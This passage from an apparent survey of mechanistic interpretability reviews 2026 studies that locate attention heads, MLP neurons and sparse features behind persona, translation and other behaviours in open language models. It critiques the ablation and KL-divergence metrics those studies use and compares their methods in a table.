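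Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined attention heads in Gemma-2-9B-it. They told the model to play a warm person who wants harmony, a charming person who wants approval, or an anxious person who avoids conflict, and compared each with a neutral character in 948 social situations. A language model judging only the text picked the right character out of five 58% of the time. From layer 14 onwards, a linear probe on the residual stream separated the three agreeable characters perfectly.

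Jain and colleagues studied 96 heads in six of the model's 42 layers. L26H12 shifts its attention more than any other head under all three characters, but they report, citing their ablations of groups of heads, that removing it barely changes the output. A researcher who relied on attention patterns would probably start with this head. They conclude that the shift results from the character the model is playing and doesn't produce the behaviour. That seems likely, though a backup head could also be hiding L26H12's effect, and recomputing DLA after the ablation would help rule this out.

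Jain and colleagues present L30H7 as the opposite case, because it didn't stand out on any of their six measures of attention and output size. Setting its output to zero did 13 to 23 times as much damage as replacing it with an average. This high ratio seems to mean that the average can replace the head's information, since using it did little damage. The head may mostly supply a constant offset. Jain and colleagues take the ratio to mean that the average can't replace that information. Zeroing L30H7 also did 2.3 times as much damage under the warm character as under the other two on average, which is better evidence that the head has some special role.

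Their results for pairs of heads are also hard to interpret. They measured damage by KL divergence and called a pair redundant if removing both heads together did much less damage than the sum of their separate effects. But if two heads back each other up, removing both should do more damage than that sum, as it did for the name movers and their backups.

Even without any interaction, KL divergence doesn't add up. If removing a head changes the logits by a small vector $\delta$, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F \delta$, where the matrix $F$ depends on the original probabilities. For two heads that don't affect each other,

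$$\mathrm{KL}_{12} \approx \mathrm{KL}_1 + \mathrm{KL}_2 + \delta_1^\top F\, \delta_2$$

The joint damage is twice the sum of the individual damages if the two changes are identical, and zero if they are exactly opposite. Jain and colleagues report ratios from 0.16 to 1.74 for pairs, all within the range that independent heads could produce. Logit differences would be easier to interpret because small independent changes add up.

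They found a similar contrast for directions in the residual stream. Adding eight directions to a neutral run at layer 18 reproduced 98% of the shift towards the approval-seeking character. Removing such directions from a run with a character had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer. They interpret this as redundancy, but they removed the directions only at the last token, so later heads could still read the description of the character at earlier positions.

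### Answers longer than one token

Most of these studies avoid long answers by scoring a single letter, number or word. This doesn't work for translation, where the right answer is a whole sentence. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose which token to study.

The clean prompt gives five sentences with their translations, then a new sentence to translate. One kind of corrupted prompt keeps the meaning of the example translations but puts them in a mixture of languages, which removes the evidence about which language to translate into. The other keeps the language but replaces the translations with unrelated sentences, which removes the evidence that the output should mean the same as the input.

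They give both runs the correct translation one token at a time, a method called teacher forcing. Before each token, they compare the two runs' predictions and choose the position where these differ most:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid c,\, y_{<i}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \tilde c,\, y_{<i})\big)$$

Here $c$ and $\tilde c$ are the clean and corrupted prompts, and $y_{<i}$ is the correct translation before position $i$. The next step is to run the corrupted prompt, replace one head's output with its average over clean prompts, and measure the rise in the log probability of the correct token at $i^*$.

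Suppose the answer is "Le chat dort", French for "The cat sleeps". If the examples mix languages, the two runs probably differ most when predicting "Le", because after that the text in both runs shows that the answer is in French. If the examples contain unrelated French sentences, the runs may differ most when predicting "chat", which depends on the meaning of the English sentence. Using the first token for both experiments could therefore miss the heads that carry meaning.

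The method can choose a position where patching has nothing to restore, because it selects the position by KL divergence over the whole vocabulary but scores the patch only on the correct token. If both runs give that token a probability of 0.3 but distribute the rest differently, the divergence can still be large. Choosing the position where the correct token's log probability drops most would avoid this.

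Lasnier and colleagues studied 20 translation directions in several families of models. Only five to ten heads stood out in each direction, and they were mostly the same ones across directions. The heads for language and for meaning were largely different. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning had a Jaccard index of 0.13, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. Lasnier and colleagues count about 1,024 heads in this model, while Zou and colleagues count 768. With 768, each group has about 38 heads and they share about nine, compared with about two expected by chance.

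A result at one token might not hold for a whole sentence, so they also tested complete translations. They gave Gemma-3-12B a sentence without saying what to do with it. At every generated token, they added the average outputs of two sets of heads, one for language and one for meaning, each about 1% of the model's heads. The translations were about as good as those from a model with explicit instructions. Ablating the chosen heads damaged translation much more than ablating random ones, and without the language heads the model could no longer keep to the right language. These tests support the choice of heads much better than the patching scores alone.

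### The studies side by side

The researchers used different stages partly because their behaviours allowed different prompt pairs.

| Study | Main model | Prompts or runs compared | Stages used | Heads found | Check by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla 70B | Multiple-choice questions with ordinary or randomised labels | DLA, attention patterns, patching, analysis of QK and OV | A small set that writes the answer, including heads for the correct letter | Compressing the heads' queries, keys and values, which worked on ordinary labels |
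| Tang and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B | Box descriptions with different objects or orders | Path patching and probes, with no DLA of single heads | Four groups for adding objects, none for removing them | Swapping groups between circuits, and erasing the removal mark |
| Zou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B | The same text with and without an added vector | Patching single heads, then a joint search | One or two routers and 32 gates per model | Redirecting attention, and combining gates and routers from different runs |
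| *When Truth Is Overridden* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Questions with and without a user's opinion | Logit lens and patching of one layer | None, because the study has no head stage | Patching the layer in both directions |
| Jain and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-it | The same situation with different characters | Logit lens, attention patterns and ablation, with no patching of heads between prompts | 26 of 96 heads that matter more for the warm character | Ablating single heads, pairs and groups |
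| Lasnier and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B and ten others | Translation examples with the language or meaning corrupted | Choice of token, then patching of heads | Five to ten that stand out in each direction | Adding the heads' outputs to a prompt with no instructions, and ablation |

None of the 2026 studies followed the full sequence from DLA through patching to the connections and function of every head. Zou and colleagues came closest to testing what individual heads do, and Tang and colleagues traced the longest chain. Jiao and colleagues, who studied conflicting examples, also used only some of the stages.

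### When MLP layers write the answer

Heads can also contribute little to the output directly. A June 2026 study of a transformer trained on elliptic curves, a family of equations from number theory, found that heads accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the logits. On the John and Mary task, by contrast, heads make most of the direct contribution. A model is more likely to need an MLP layer's non-linear function to calculate a new answer from several inputs than to copy a name.

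The heads can be important even if their share of the logits is small. Suppose two tokens carry the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 1 or −1, and the answer depends on $x_1 x_2$. A head copies $x_1$ to the last token, where $x_2$ already is, in a direction that doesn't affect the logits. An MLP layer there multiplies the two numbers and writes the product in the answer's direction. All the variance in the logits then comes from the MLP layer and none from the head, but the model can't calculate the answer without the head, because information from another position can only reach the MLP layer through a head.

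For such behaviours, a researcher can patch MLP outputs at each layer and position, then use path patching to find which heads feed the MLP layers that matter. This would show what information each MLP layer depends on but not how the layer combines it, so the next step is to split the layer into smaller units.

### Neurons and sparse features

A neuron with activation $a_i$ and output vector $w_i$ has a DLA of $a_i (w_i \cdot d)/\sigma$, ignoring the centring. Patching and ablation also use the same formulas as for heads. The main difference is the number of units. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads but 458,752 neurons, so researchers usually need attribution patching to narrow them down.

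Explanations based on neurons can be much smaller. In Ahmad and colleagues' work on true and false statements, one or two neurons accounted for much of the model's verdict. But a neuron has no attention pattern to show where its information came from, and it may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have to infer its role from the texts that activate it and the components that feed it.

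Sparse autoencoders, which Kissane and colleagues used on heads, try to separate such mixed roles. In terms of their learned directions, called features, an activation $x$ is the sum

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i v_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error, the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Patching a feature changes $f_i$ and leaves the other terms unchanged. The error must stay in the sum because dropping it changes the model. If the features contribute 2.5 to a logit difference of 4 and the error contributes 1.5, more than a third of the direct contribution is unexplained, however clear the features are.

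A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a network of sparse features that learns to produce the same output from the same input. This makes the steps inside the layer easier to follow. But the transcoder is a separately trained approximation, and Zou and colleagues object that its features may not match the model's own computation. This is partly why they chose to study attention heads.

Their results can be compared with earlier work on introspection by Macar and colleagues, who used transcoders. As Zou and colleagues describe it, Macar and colleagues found early features that carry evidence of a change and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise produce the default answer that nothing happened. Both studies found that whether a model reports a change depends on a separate mechanism. This agreement is encouraging because the studies examined different units and used different tasks.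 Neither study traces the full route between heads and MLP features, so it is still unclear whether they found two parts of the same mechanism.

No AI developer appears to have published a report in 2026 that locates the individual attention heads behind a behaviour in one of its frontier models. Outside researchers can't do this for models with private weights, because every method here needs access to the activations. The work covered here locates individual heads in models of up to 70 billion parameters, including Chinchilla in 2023 and Llama-3.1-70B in 2026.
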